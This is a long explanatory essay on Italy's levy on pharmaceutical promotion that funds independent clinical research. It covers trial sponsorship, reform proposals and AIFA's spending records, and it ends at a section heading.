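# Levies on drug companies to fund independent clinical research, and whether the model could pay for dangerous capability testing of AI

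## Who pays for drug trials, who controls them, and what a levy would change

A levy for independent clinical research is a compulsory charge on drug companies that funds trials no company controls. Italy has had one since 2004. Companies pay a share of their spending on promoting their medicines into a fund at the Agenzia Italiana del Farmaco (AIFA), the national medicines agency, and part of the fund goes to researchers in hospitals and universities. The changes a levy could bring depend on what the organisation in charge of a trial gets to decide.

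### What the sponsor of a trial decides

In a randomised trial, researchers recruit patients with the same condition and randomly assign each to one treatment or another. When doctors choose who gets a new drug, they tend to give it to particular patients, perhaps the sickest, so a later comparison would mix the drug's effect with differences between the patients. With enough patients, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, severity and even characteristics nobody measured. A difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance is then probably caused by the treatment.

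"Enough patients" is where much of the money goes. A textbook rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold of significance:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the average share of patients who have the bad outcome (a relapse, say) and $d$ is the difference in that share between the groups. If a drug cuts relapses from 20% to 10%, the trial needs about 200 patients per group. If 10% of patients relapse on one drug and 8% on another, it needs almost 3,300 per group. A comparative trial, which tests a drug against another active treatment, is usually designed to detect a small difference like this, which makes it far more expensive than a trial against placebo.

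The sponsor of a trial is the company or institution legally responsible for it. In a trial of a new tablet for high blood pressure, the sponsor chooses the question, such as whether the tablet lowers blood pressure over twelve weeks or whether people who do well on an older drug should switch. The sponsor also chooses the comparator, which can be a placebo or the older drug, and sets the older drug's dose. A low dose makes the new tablet look more effective, and a high dose makes it look easier to tolerate. Finally, the sponsor chooses which outcome to measure. A trial can measure a change in blood pressure within weeks, but measuring the effect on strokes, which are what patients care about, takes years and thousands of participants.

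The analysis also leaves the sponsor room to influence the result. Someone has to decide whether patients who stopped taking the tablet still count, and which of the many measurements is the main one. A sponsor that tests twenty unrelated outcomes of a useless drug at the 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), so researchers are supposed to fix the main outcome in a written protocol before the trial starts. Finally, the sponsor usually decides when and where to publish, and how to word the conclusion. EU law now obliges sponsors to post a summary of results in a public database, but doctors are less likely to read that than a journal article.

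Nearly all of these choices have an innocent justification. Relying on twelve weeks of readings, for example, does bring a useful drug to patients sooner. This makes the choices hard for outsiders to police, so researchers have to measure the size of any resulting bias by comparing sponsored trials with independent ones.

Regulators limit which trials can go ahead. A trial in Italy needs authorisation from AIFA and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. AIFA assessed 764 trials in 2023, authorised 611 and refused 4.6%. But while an agency like this can object to a dangerous or badly designed study, it has no say over a more useful study that nobody submitted.

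Companies make these decisions in most Italian trials. They sponsored 505 of the 611 trials that AIFA authorised in 2023, or 82.7%. Hospitals, universities, research institutes, scientific associations, foundations and local health authorities sponsored the other 106. The company share rose to 85.1% of 669 trials in 2024, according to AboutPharma's *Sperimentazioni cliniche, i conti tornano ma la sfida è il sistema*, a trade-press account of AIFA's next annual report. Adnkronos' *Ricerca sui tumori, solo 6% degli studi clinici no profit è italiano* breaks the 669 down into 569 commercial trials and 100 non-profit ones. Only 43 of the non-profit trials were Italian, and the rest were international. The non-profit share is therefore back at about 15%, its 2022 level, which AIFA described as an all-time low.

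These are counts of protocols, and a protocol may cover thirty patients or three thousand. They also record each trial's sponsor, which shows who controls the trial but not necessarily who pays for it. A university's trial can still count as non-profit when the manufacturer supplies the drugs for free.

### Why some trials attract no company

Suppose a company sells a tablet that patients take for twelve months after an operation to keep a disease from coming back. The tablet brings in €200 million a year, and the patent has five years to run. Some surgeons suspect that six months of treatment would work just as well, and a trial to find out would cost €15 million.

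If the surgeons are right, doctors will halve the course and the company will lose about €100 million a year. If they are wrong, doctors will go on prescribing twelve months, as they do already, and the company will have spent €15 million to stay where it was. Write $q$ for the probability that six months is enough. Over five years the company's expected return, in millions of euros, is $-15 - 500q$, which is negative for every value of $q$. The health service that buys the tablets faces the same sum with the sign of the second term reversed, $500q - 15$, and comes out ahead once $q$ exceeds 3%. (This pretends that the answer arrives at once. A trial that took three years would leave only two years of savings before the patent ran out, and the threshold would be 7.5%.)

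Nobody here has behaved badly, because directors would have to justify spending shareholders' money on that trial. The company might have a financial reason to run it if many doctors had already started to shorten the course, since the results could win back lost sales. Otherwise, the trial will happen only if someone else pays.

Off-patent drugs fail to attract companies for a different reason. Once a patent lapses, several manufacturers sell the same molecule at a low price, so a company that paid to prove a new use for it would share the extra sales with rivals that had paid nothing. Italy's COVID-19 trials are a rough illustration. According to Info Data's *La maggior parte degli studi su COVID-19 sono stati condotti da enti* (2023), the early trials concentrated on existing drugs, and non-profit sponsors ran 61 of the 107 trials that AIFA authorised between 2020 and 2022, while companies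 ran 46. This nearly reverses the normal pattern. Procedure may have contributed as well as incentives, because an emergency decree sent every COVID-19 trial to a single ethics committee, which is easier for a small university office to deal with than many.

Companies ran most rare-disease trials in 2024, despite the common argument that these diseases have too few patients to repay the cost of a trial. According to AboutPharma, 188 of that year's 669 trials were for rare diseases. Companies ran 176 of them, and the other 12 were non-profit, down from 34 the year before. EU law rewards the developer of an orphan drug (a medicine for a disease that affects no more than 5 people in 10,000) with years of market exclusivity, and prices can be very high. But companies have little reason to study rare-disease questions that won't lead to a new product, such as whether an old, cheap medicine helps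 or how long treatment should last.

Companies also have little incentive to compare drugs already in use. To sell a new medicine in Europe, a company has to show that its benefits outweigh its harms, which it can often do without testing it against the best existing treatment. After approval, the seller of a market leader has little to gain from a direct comparison. Giuseppe Procopio, who heads a federation of Italian cancer-trial groups, told Adnkronos that direct comparisons are lacking among the CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of breast cancer drugs, and among the immune checkpoint inhibitors that doctors use against melanoma and cancers of the lung, kidney and bladder. He has an interest in saying so, because his member groups would run such trials if they were funded, but it is fairly easy to check whether a trial exists.

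Companies do run some head-to-head trials, because a favorable result can increase sales. They have a strong incentive to choose comparisons they expect to win and to seek influence over the rival drug's dose.

### Missing trials and trials that an interested party shaped

A levy is meant to solve two problems that need different remedies. In the case of the twelve-month tablet, doctors have no evidence on six months because nobody had a reason to run the trial. In the case of the blood pressure tablet, the evidence exists, but the party with most to gain chose the comparator, the outcome and the wording.

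Almost any source of money, including taxes, could pay for a trial that nobody has run. Regulators could also order the company to run it, as European regulators already do with some safety studies after a medicine goes on sale. Money alone does not stop a company from shaping a trial in its own favour. Preventing that requires someone with no stake in the result to control the protocol and the data.

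A levy-funded trial can meet both needs if the money passes through a pooled fund. When a manufacturer pays a university directly to study its drug, the university may formally be the sponsor, but the manufacturer chose it, and researchers who hope for another grant know that. A pooled fund combines payments from many firms, and no firm chooses or pays the researchers who test its product.

However, this effect is limited to the trials that the fund supports. Companies would have designed their 569 Italian trials of 2024 the same way with or without a levy, including the trials used to win approval for new drugs. An independent trial may later correct a company's findings, and the prospect of one might make the company more careful, but the company still controls the original evidence. Some reformers want the public to commission the original trials too.

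Trials may also be missing for reasons other than a shortage of money. Massimo Di Maio, president of Aiom, the Italian association of medical oncologists, told Adnkronos that experienced trial staff keep leaving for drug companies and the contract research firms that serve them. Aiom also objects to limits on using medicines that the health service already reimburses in trials of other doses, durations or sequences. The six-month trial would have to use medicines in this way. *Ricerca clinica in Italia* (De Paola, 2024) reproduces a rule under which the Italian health service pays for authorised medicines in non-profit trials for indications it covers, unless the drug comes free.

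AIFA has suggested that academic sponsors find it harder to adapt to the new EU trial rules, which since 2024 have required every new application to go through one European portal. The figures are consistent with this, since commercial trials rose from 505 to 569 in the same year that non-profit trials fell from 106 to 100 under the same rules. Hospital consultants often lack the kind of department that handles the paperwork at a company. AboutPharma concludes that support for independent research has to cover the professional staff behind a trial as well as the trial itself. If that is right, a levy that pays only for individual projects will fund fewer trials than its budget suggests.

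### Four combinations of payer and controller

Since payment and control can come apart, there are four ways to arrange a trial.

| | A company controls the trial | A public or non-profit body controls the trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry pays** | The ordinary commercial trial | A trial that a levy finances through a pooled fund |
| **Taxpayers pay** | A company trial with a public grant or tax credit | A trial under a tax-financed research programme |

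In Italy, far more money goes into ordinary commercial trials than into other kinds. Marcello Cattani, president of the industry association Farmindustria, puts company spending on clinical research in the country at more than €800 million a year, in LaPresse's *Ricerca, Italia lenta nei trial clinici* (2026). This is the industry's own figure, which he gave while arguing for faster trial procedures. Taxpayer subsidies for company trials help with the problem of missing trials but not with the problem of company control, because the company still writes the protocol.

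The Italian fund belongs in the top right-hand cell. According to AIFA's *Rapporto sulle attività 2025* (2026), the agency concentrates on trials that companies do not need for marketing approval, especially comparative trials. In 2025 it opened two grant competitions, one of €17.8 million for rare diseases and one of €20 million for antimicrobial resistance and precision medicine. Together they total less than 5% of what companies say they spend on trials in Italy in a year.

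The fit is not perfect. AIFA sets the subject of a call and chooses among the proposals, but the winning researchers bring their own question and their hospital or university becomes the sponsor. In a fully publicly commissioned trial, the public body would set the question itself. Taxpayers also carry part of the cost, since the health service buys many of the drugs that non-profit trials use. Companies may also try to recover the levy through their prices, and the health service, as the main buyer, would then pay some of it. But AIFA negotiates those prices, so companies cannot simply add the levy to them.

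The trials in the two cells on the right could be identical, with the same protocol, hospital and published result. The case for a levy over general taxation therefore rests on whether it is fairer to charge the industry and whether a finance ministry would find it harder to cut an earmarked payment, which the law reserves for stated purposes. The case for independent control is separate and does not depend on who pays. Tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities now raise the same question of who should pay and who should control them, as developers pay for or run many of these tests themselves.

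## The case for publicly commissioned trials and the main proposals

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and if it is hard to shut anyone out. Trial results always meet the first condition. For example, every doctor in the world can use the finding that six months of tablets work as well as twelve without using it up. Results meet the second condition only if someone publishes them, and a company can keep its results to itself.

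Lewis, Reichman and So (2007), three Duke University scholars, build their argument in *The Case for Public Funding and Public Oversight of Clinical Trials* on this idea. A public good is worth what all its users gain from it, but a private buyer counts only its own gain. If user $i$ gains $b_i$ from a trial that costs $c$, the trial is worth running whenever

$$\sum_i b_i > c,$$

while a single payer will run it only if its own gain exceeds $c$. Suppose twenty national health services would each save €5 million from a trial that costs €15 million. Between them they would gain €100 million, yet none would pay for it alone, and each would do best to wait for another to go first. Among the missing studies, Lewis and colleagues count research into suspected side effects as well as head-to-head comparisons and new uses for old drugs.

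This explains why nobody runs some useful trials, but it gives no reason to take over the trials that companies already run. For that, reformers rely on a second argument, about trust. Suppose 30% of new drugs are really better than the older treatment, and a fair trial gives a positive result for 80% of the better drugs and 5% of the others. A doctor who reads a positive result can then be about 87% confident that the drug is better:

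$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.87$$

If sellers can instead choose a weak dose of the older drug for the comparison, so that 30% of the drugs that are no better also appear better, the doctor's confidence should fall to 53%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who can't rerun the trial faces the same problem. It also hurts the seller of a good drug, because doctors who have learned to discount company trials will discount its trial too.

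Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, blamed the terms on which companies sponsor trials. In AlterNet's *The Drug Profiteers* (2004), she recalled that companies used to give an academic centre a grant and wait for the results, but had since come to control trials from design to publication. The law professor Marc Rodwin points out in *Independent Clinical Trials to Test Drugs* (2012) that hiring outside researchers does not restore the lost independence, because they still depend on the company for work.

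### Who would pay, choose, run and own

The idea of a pooled fund for drug testing is decades older than the Italian levy. In 1971 Gaylord Nelson, a US senator, introduced a bill that would have made the federal government responsible for all the tests behind an application to sell a new drug. As Rodwin recounts, the health secretary would have sent each drug for testing to either a new centre inside the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, or an independent organisation. Drug companies would have paid for everything through a common fund, and the secretary would have published the methods and results. Companies could still have run their own trials, subject to regulation and public disclosure. Nelson reintroduced the proposal in every Congress until he lost his seat in 1980, but it never became law.

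In 1977, a federal review panel preferred a simpler arrangement, in which the government would hire and pay the researchers, then bill the company whose drug they had tested. This would end the researchers' dependence on the company without a pooled fund, because the company would pay for the research without choosing who did it. The arrangement would not fund trials that no company wants, such as one testing six months of a tablet normally taken for twelve, because there would be no company to bill.

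Silvio Garattini asked for less in *Independent Clinical Research*, an interview from the early years of AIFA's calls, republished by Fedaiisf, a federation of Italian drug representatives. Garattini directed the Mario Negri Institute, a pharmacological research centre in Milan, and chaired AIFA's research commission. He accepted that companies have a right to submit their own studies, but objected to regulators having only those studies to rely on. He said that people who want a product approved tend to stress whatever favours it, even unconsciously. He therefore backed the idea that independent bodies should conduct at least one of the phase III studies, the large trials that usually come last before approval, in each new drug's application.

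The company would still choose which drug to develop, and an independent body would run one of the decisive trials. The company, a levy or taxpayers could fund what Garattini demanded. It would achieve little unless the independent body also controlled the protocol and the data, because otherwise that body would resemble the contractors that companies already hire. The 1977 panel had rejected a similar mixed system on the ground that it would put more people through trials and cost more than independent testing alone. That objection is much weaker if the independent trial replaces one of the company's. Garattini also had an institutional interest, because the Mario Negri Institute, which by Rodwin's account conducts about 80 trials a year, would have been an obvious candidate for the work.

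Angell wanted to move drug trials from companies to a public institute. The clearest summary of her plan comes from an opponent, the former FDA official Henry Miller, in *The Truth About Marcia Angell* (Miller 2004). He describes an Institute for Prescription Drug Trials within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, that would administer trials and contract with independent researchers at academic medical centres. Companies would pay a levy into a pooled fund, and their contributions would not depend on which drugs the institute tested. The institute would set priorities, and companies would lose control over the testing of their own products, including the power over data and publication that Angell complained about.

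Angell also wanted regulators to require tests of new drugs against existing ones as well as placebos. According to California Healthline's *Former New England Journal of Medicine Editor Discusses Views on Pharmaceutical Industry*, she called this the "single most important change" and said Congress could make it by redefining "safe and effective". She restated the case for the institute in a medical journal in 2008. The blog Health Care Renewal (2008) agreed with her account of the problem but suggested that a non-profit body outside government might fill the institute's role, and that it should also cover medical devices and diagnostic tests.

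Lewis and colleagues would let the government award testing contracts by competition to public or private organisations with no ties to drug companies, instead of running the trials itself. Public health priorities would guide the awards. Scientific panels, advised by the regulator, would check trial designs for bias and insist on appropriate comparison treatments. The results, especially unfavourable ones, would be public. Reichman (2009), in *Rethinking the Role of Clinical Trial Data in International Intellectual Property Law*, later contrasted this public-good approach with drug developers' growing exclusive rights over their data.

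The three would accept a tax on the industry, general revenue or both to fund the trials, and hope that lower drug prices would offset the public cost. But they want companies to keep paying a significant share, because a company that could test drugs for free would submit marginal ones as well as promising ones. The public share would rise with a drug's expected benefit. They would phase in the change, first putting company-sponsored trials under federal management and then running pilot projects for the most promising drugs. A later article in the Health and Human Rights Journal, *Remove the For-Profit Variable from Clinical Drug Trials*, calls for full public funding, which would remove that deterrent to submitting weak drugs.

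### Baker's costing

The economist Dean Baker took up the Duke plan and tried to show that it could pay for itself. *The Benefits and Savings from Publicly-Funded Clinical Trials of Prescription Drugs* (Baker, 2008) proposes giving federal contracts of 8 to 12 years to private testing firms with no financial link to drug companies. Congress would provide the money. The firms would choose which drugs to test based on how much each drug might improve public health, and several firms would cover each field, so that one could test a drug that another had passed over. All trial data would go online, including individual patients' answers with identifying details removed. Messages between drug companies and testing firms would also be public, and the two could not discuss a test privately.

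Baker puts the cost at $20 billion a year at 2007 prices. He projects two estimates of the industry's research spending forward to 2007, which gives about $22 billion and $52 billion. The larger estimate, from the industry's association, includes research abroad and research done after a drug is approved. Roughly half of research spending goes on clinical trials, so the range for trials is about $11 billion to $26 billion, and he takes a figure in the upper half. As a check, he calculates that $20 billion would pay for 253 trials a year at an average of $79 million each, or about three for each drug that the FDA approves. At a lower estimate of $37.7 million per trial, it would pay for 530.

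The money is supposed to come from Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people over 65. Its drug costs were $55 billion in 2007, and Baker assumes that it could negotiate prices 40% lower, roughly what the government's health service for veterans already paid. He lets the cost of trials grow at the same rate as Medicare's drug costs. Once the programme is running fully, the yearly net saving on drug costs of $S$ is therefore

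$$\left(0.40 - \frac{20}{55}\right) S \approx 0.036\,S.$$

With a start in 2011 and four years to build up, Medicare would save $547.5 billion by 2020 in the cautious version and spend $496.8 billion on trials, leaving a surplus of $50.7 billion. At a 60% price cut, the surplus would be $324.4 billion. The margin in the cautious version is thin, because the plan breaks even at a price cut of about 36%. At 30%, Medicare would lose about $86 billion over the same ten years.

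A larger difficulty is that the savings come from lower drug prices, not from the trials. Medicare could negotiate those prices without paying for any trials, and under a 2022 law it has done so for selected drugs. Baker presents the two measures as an exchange in which the government pays for testing and the industry accepts lower prices. Within Medicare the exchange is nearly even, since at 2007 levels companies would lose $22 billion in revenue and save $20 billion in costs. But he also counts savings from extending the lower prices to state governments and private insurers, which brings the net saving to $1,078 billion over ten years. The industry would lose all of that, even after what it saved on trials. Companies would cover some of the loss by cutting marketing, as he intends, but he does not estimate how much they would cut from the search for new drugs.

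### Why charge promotion

Under these plans, either drug companies in general or taxpayers would pay. Italy instead chose a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional spending. Promotion comes from companies with an interest in the sale, and independent evidence is supposed to balance it. The levy is attractive because the companies that spend the most on persuading doctors also pay the most for evidence that might correct their claims.

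Evidence on drug promotion suggested that the balance needed correcting. In *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion* (2012), the Canadian physician and health-policy researcher Joel Lexchin gives the example of gabapentin, whose sales rose from $98 million in 1995 to nearly $3 billion in 2004 after illegal promotion for uses with no scientific basis. Ordinary penalties look weak compared with such sales. In *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* (2015), Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari counted 1,133 cases between 2004 and 2012 in which the industry's own watchdogs in Britain and Sweden found a breach of the advertising code, mostly through misleading claims. The charges amounted to 0.0051% of companies' annual sales in Britain and 0.014% in Sweden.

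A levy on promotion may also cost the industry less than it raises. Baker notes in passing that much marketing is defensive, with each company sending representatives to doctors because its rivals do. If they all cut back together, total sales would barely change and the companies would keep the money they saved. A tax that leads them all to cut back therefore benefits some of them.

Taxing promotion has a weakness, because a tax meant to discourage something raises less as it succeeds, while a research fund needs steady money for trials that last years. If companies in a country declare €1 billion of promotion, a 5% levy raises €50 million. If they then cut promotion by 30%, the levy raises only €35 million, but doctors hear fewer sales pitches. If they instead relabel 30% of it as medical education, or move that money into staff costs, which the Italian levy excludes, the fund loses the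 same amount and doctors hear as many pitches as before.

Lexchin judges ways of raising money by whether the income is stable and predictable and leaves the recipient independent. He was looking for money to regulate advertising, but stability and predictability matter equally for trials. He thinks a charge on promotion would meet those two criteria unless promotion fell dramatically. His closest example is a Canadian board that reviews printed drug advertising and is funded by a fee for each item. It would lose income if companies moved to other kinds of promotion, though by 2012 this had not happened. A 5% charge gives companies little reason to change their marketing, so a fund is more at risk from changes they would make anyway, such as a move to a cheaper way of reaching doctors.

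Independence is harder to judge. Lexchin worries that a regulator that depends on industry fees may grow too close to the companies, but he reports no data confirming this for the Canadian board. A research fund financed by a levy on promotion has a stake in that promotion, since its income grows when companies advertise more.

A charge on sales would avoid most of this. Baker cites an estimate that US companies spent 18.2% of sales on marketing. At that ratio, a 0.9% levy on sales would raise about as much as a 5% levy on promotion, from a base that companies can't easily relabel. But what a company pays towards evidence would no longer depend on how much it spends persuading doctors, and companies that barely advertise would be charged too. The sales levy looks better for a fund that only needs reliable income.

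### The case against, and the replies

By the time a drug is tested in patients, its maker has spent years on chemistry, animal studies and dosing, and probably knows better than anyone which patients and doses to try. Picking compounds that will succeed is difficult. Miller says that one in 5,000 screened compounds becomes a medicine, and that only three in ten approved drugs recover their research costs. A company that chooses badly loses its own money, while an official who turns down a good drug loses nothing, and the patients it would have helped never find out. This argument about incentives doesn't depend on Miller's comparison of Angell's plan to Soviet central planning.

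The strength of this objection depends on who chooses the drugs to be tested. Rodwin favours having independent researchers design and run the trials, while companies choose the drugs and, in most versions, pay for the trials. Companies would still decide what to develop, but they would have to persuade outsiders about the dose. Baker would let the testing firms choose the drugs, so the objection applies fully to his proposal. He replies that a company could still pay for a trial that every testing firm had refused. But he also predicts that such trials would probably be unprofitable if drug prices were much lower, so companies could seldom afford to run them.

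Officials and industry raised the dangers of delay and political steering in the 1970s. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, warned that government testing would lead to government research priorities and that monopolies of any kind stagnate. The manufacturers' association predicted a drastic slowdown in research. Rodwin answers that human trials already take six to nine years, so taking somewhat longer to select researchers would add little, and that the law could extend a drug's market exclusivity to compensate. This is reasonable, but he does not measure how quickly a public agency would place and manage such contracts. Reformers can reply to the concern about political steering that profit steers research too. Both dangers are smaller for a fund that works alongside company trials, as Italy's does, because a slow call for proposals then delays only the trials the fund pays for.

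Schmidt also doubted that government-chosen researchers would do better work. A 1977 study of 39 toxicology laboratories gives him some support. It found that compliance with good practice ranged from 32% to 98%, and that university laboratories did worse than commercial ones. Independence removes a motive to favour the product, but it does not make researchers more competent. The National Cancer Institute, a part of the NIH that contracted out the testing of chemicals, had found ways to check its contractors. It sent compounds under code so that the laboratory did not know what it was testing, and sometimes included a substance whose effects were already known. It also used several laboratories and gave the statistical analysis to a separate organisation.

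These checks do not deal with a laboratory that earns most of its income from drug companies and takes the occasional public contract, because it still has a reason to avoid offending its main customers. Rodwin would bar such firms from public contracts, or at least restrict contracts to organisations that earn no more than 40% of their revenue from manufacturers. A stricter rule would leave fewer experienced bidders. Angell would use academic medical centres, but the same conflict of interest arises there, since most medical school faculty members have financial ties to health-care companies, according to Health Care Renewal.

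Paying for the trials is another problem. If companies pay, they will try to recover the money through prices, and if taxpayers pay, trials compete with hospitals for money. A plan that relies on lower drug prices to cover the cost also reduces the reward for finding new drugs. DiMasi (2007), an economist whose estimates of trial costs Baker uses, would keep patents and make drugs affordable by other means, such as low patient charges in rich countries and tiered prices and subsidies in poorer ones. That would address the complaint about access but leave companies in charge of the evidence, which was the original complaint. Cost is less of a problem for a small levy, which requires no change in patents or prices.

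A cheaper remedy is to make companies register every trial before it starts and publish the full data afterwards. Outsiders could then catch a sponsor that had changed the main outcome or hidden a bad result. The rule would cover every company trial, including the hundreds that a modest fund would never pay for, and the public would pay only for the database and enforcement. The United States has required registration since 2007. Rodwin reports that companies have not fully complied, but that is a reason to enforce the law before replacing the whole system.

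Lewis and colleagues reply that disclosure can only reveal the results of studies that were done. A company can avoid a study that might hurt its product. If it tests a new tablet against too low a dose of the old one, full publication lets readers see the flaw, but they can't tell from the data how the new tablet would have fared against a proper dose. Publicly commissioned trials are therefore worth their much higher cost to the extent that the bias comes from companies' choice of questions and comparators. If companies mostly conduct fair trials and report them selectively, disclosure is better value.

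## What Italy's law collects, where the money goes and when the calls stopped

Article 48 of a 2003 decree, which parliament converted into Law 326 that November, contains Italy's levy. The article mainly caps what the national health service may spend on medicines and creates AIFA from 1 January 2004. Paragraphs 17 to 19 set out who pays the levy, how much they pay and what AIFA may do with the money (Ministero della Salute, *Legge 326 del 2003*, 2003).

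### What companies declare and pay

By 30 April each year, every drug company must certify to AIFA how much it spent on promotion in the previous year and break the total down by type of expense. By the same date it must pay 5% of that total, after subtracting the cost of the staff who do the promoting. A law on rare diseases, Law 175 of 2021, added another 2% on the same base, so companies now make a single payment of 7%, according to AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution* (2025). If a company's promotion costs $P$ in total, of which $W$ is staff, it owes

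$$0.07\,(P - W).$$

A company that spends €10 million on promotion, including €6 million on sales representatives, pays 7% of the remaining €4 million, or €280,000. AIFA (2026) told companies that $P$ must already include the staff costs, so the base can never fall below zero. A company that declared only the other €4 million and then subtracted its €6 million of staff costs would get a negative base and owe nothing. Companies that claim the deduction must also attach a detailed description of those costs.

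The deduction probably exempts a large part of promotional spending from the levy, because companies spend heavily on the salaries of representatives who visit doctors. It also makes the levy depend on how companies promote their drugs. A company that moves €1 million from advertising to representatives' salaries pays €70,000 less.

Companies seem to pay what they declare. AIFA's *Bilancio di esercizio e nota integrativa al 31/12/2025* (2026), the agency's annual accounts, lists only about €4,000 of unpaid 5% contributions, all more than five years old. AIFA owes companies about €49,000 in contributions it has to refund. But these figures don't show whether companies declare everything, because the accounts wouldn't list a contribution owed on an undeclared expense. Paragraphs 17 to 19 don't provide for an audit or a penalty.

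### How the law divides the money

Paragraph 19 splits the 5% in half. One half goes into a national fund that pays for patients' orphan drugs and for promising medicines that treat serious diseases but are not yet on the market. This half pays for treatment rather than research, and some of it presumably returns to the industry, since companies sell many of these drugs.

AIFA must spend the other half on four things. The first is setting up a centre for independent information about medicines. The second is a pharmacovigilance programme, run with Italy's regions, that looks for side effects of medicines already on sale. The third is research, particularly comparative trials that show whether a drug adds anything to existing treatment, and studies of orphan and life-saving drugs. The fourth is other work on information, pharmacovigilance and research, plus staff training.

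The research purpose has widened since 2003. The current wording, reproduced in AIFA's *Revisione del Budget 2025* (2025), also covers trials of a medicine for uses outside its marketing authorisation. Regions and national scientific societies can request such trials. This provision suits off-patent drugs with possible new uses.

The law gives no percentages for the four purposes, so AIFA could legally put most of this half into research or very little of it. Independent trials therefore have no guaranteed share, whereas the orphan-drug fund always gets half of the 5%. AIFA has to spend the extra 2% on rare diseases.

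The figures for 2025 show how AIFA uses this freedom. By July companies had paid €47,475,922, of which €13,564,549 came from the 2%. AIFA's budget does not give the promotional spending behind these payments, but it follows from them:

$$\frac{€13{,}564{,}549}{0.02} \approx €678 \text{ million}.$$

The other €33,911,373 came from the 5% levy, so companies must have declared about €678 million of promotion for 2024, excluding staff. AIFA set aside half of the levy money, €16,955,687 to the nearest euro, for orphan drugs.

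| Purpose | Allocation in 2025 (€ million) | Per €100 of declared promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan and not-yet-marketed drugs for patients | 16.96 | €2.50 |
| Rare-disease studies (the extra 2%) | 13.56 | €2.00 |
| Independent research on medicines | 5.00 | €0.74 |
| Drug information | 1.00 | €0.15 |
| Pharmacovigilance | 2.00 | €0.29 |
| Other information, safety, research and training | 8.96 | €1.32 |
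| **Total** | **47.48** | **€7.00** |

For every €100 companies spend on promotion, 74 cents goes to the kind of research the 2003 law describes. The extra 2% brings the research total to €2.74, but a trial comparing two common blood pressure drugs could not use that additional €2. The €15 million, six-month trial in the earlier example would use up three years of the €5 million annual allocation.

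AIFA's *Costi della produzione*, a breakdown of the agency's costs for 2025, shows €12 million set aside for pharmacovigilance. Only €1 million of that comes from the levy, and AIFA adds to this from the fees it charges for its services. Subtracting the full €12 million from the second half of the 5% would therefore understate what is left for the other three purposes, giving only about €5 million for all three together.

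The largest share of the second half goes to the mixed category. AIFA spent €7.6 million on this category in 2025, including about €6.6 million on its own staff (salaries, social contributions, bonuses and payroll tax) and €416,000 on scientific and technical subscriptions. AIFA is entitled to spend the levy on staff, since the budget describes them as working on the activities the law lists, and a 2007 law provided for 60 posts that the levy now helps to fund. But AIFA spends more of the levy on its employees than it allocates to independent research.

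AIFA states in a footnote to its budget that no information centre currently operates and that several offices share the work. AIFA spent €1.1 million on information in 2025. A little over €520,000 of that went on campaigns and printing, and most of the rest went on staff.

A small part of the levy reaches the treasury. Public spending laws oblige AIFA to pay certain "savings" into the state budget each year, and in 2025 it charged about €244,000 of these payments to the information, pharmacovigilance and mixed categories. This is only 0.7% of the 5% levy, so the earmarking has kept nearly all the money out of the treasury.

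### Has the levy shrunk its own base?

The orphan-drug fund's yearly share always equals 2.5% of the promotion companies declare, so it can be used to check whether they have declared less since the rate went up. AIFA's *Costi della produzione* for 2023 gives the share as €13.2 million for 2022 and €15.1 million for 2023, and the next edition gives €16.3 million for 2024. These amounts imply declared promotion of about €526 million, €604 million and €651 million. The figure for the 2025 payments is €678 million.

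This is a rise of 29% in three years. Part of it is probably a recovery from the pandemic, which still limited conferences and visits in 2021, the year the first figure describes, because each payment reflects the previous year's spending. Inflation also explains some of the rise. But companies declared more promotion each year even though the rate had gone up from 5% to 7%, so there is no sign yet that the levy is reducing its own revenue.

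For researchers, a steady income helps only if AIFA passes it on.

### How much AIFA has paid to researchers

When a company pays the levy, AIFA records the research share as a liability rather than income, because it must still spend the money on research. When a study qualifies for a payment, AIFA books the cost and releases the same amount as income. The research programme therefore adds nothing to the agency's surplus, and the cost booked in a year shows roughly how much AIFA spent on research.

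AIFA booked €3.5 million of research contributions in 2022, €4.6 million in 2023, €6.4 million in 2024 and €3.9 million in 2025. The total is €18.5 million, or 15% of the roughly €123 million that companies paid under the 5% levy over those four years. Most of the 2025 money went to old studies, with about €2.6 million for the 2016 call and €103,000 for the 2012 call.

Meanwhile the unspent money grew. The accounts allow a full count of the research money that AIFA held at the end of 2025.

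| Research money held on 31 December 2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Rare-disease call of 2025 | 17.8 |
| Second call of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Cancer and cardiovascular calls of 2023 | 11.0 |
| Older calls, up to 2018 | 7.9 |
| Research allocation for 2025 | 5.0 |
| Money from 2010–2025 with no call assigned | 26.1 |
| Remaining money from the extra 2% | 31.4 |
| **Total (before rounding)** | **119.1** |

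At the average rate of the past four years, AIFA would need about 26 years to pay this out. The two 2025 calls should speed up payments considerably, since they account for almost a third of the total. Before AIFA assigned €20 million to the second call, €43.3 million was not assigned to any call, enough to pay for almost three trials like the six-month one.

The rare-disease money had not moved at all. The 2% is four-fifths of the 2.5% that goes to the orphan-drug fund. If companies began paying it in 2022 and AIFA spent none of it, the balance at the end of 2024 should have been

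$$0.8 \times (13.153 + 15.088 + 16.266) \approx €35.606 \text{ million}.$$

The accounts give €35,605,939. Companies had therefore paid the extra charge three times before any study received money from it. AIFA spent none of it in 2025 either, and only moved €17.8 million into the budget of the rare-disease call.

The idle money earns almost nothing, so inflation reduces its value. AIFA held €597 million in its treasury account at the end of 2025, most of it earmarked for research, orphan drugs and pharmacovigilance, but its financial income for the year was €6,759. At 2% annual inflation, €10 million left idle for ten years buys what €8.2 million would have bought at the start.

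The orphan-drug fund also has a large reserve of €95.2 million, of which €65.4 million was uncommitted at the end of 2025. But the fund paid out €21.0 million that year, more than it took in and about five times what researchers received.

### How a call works

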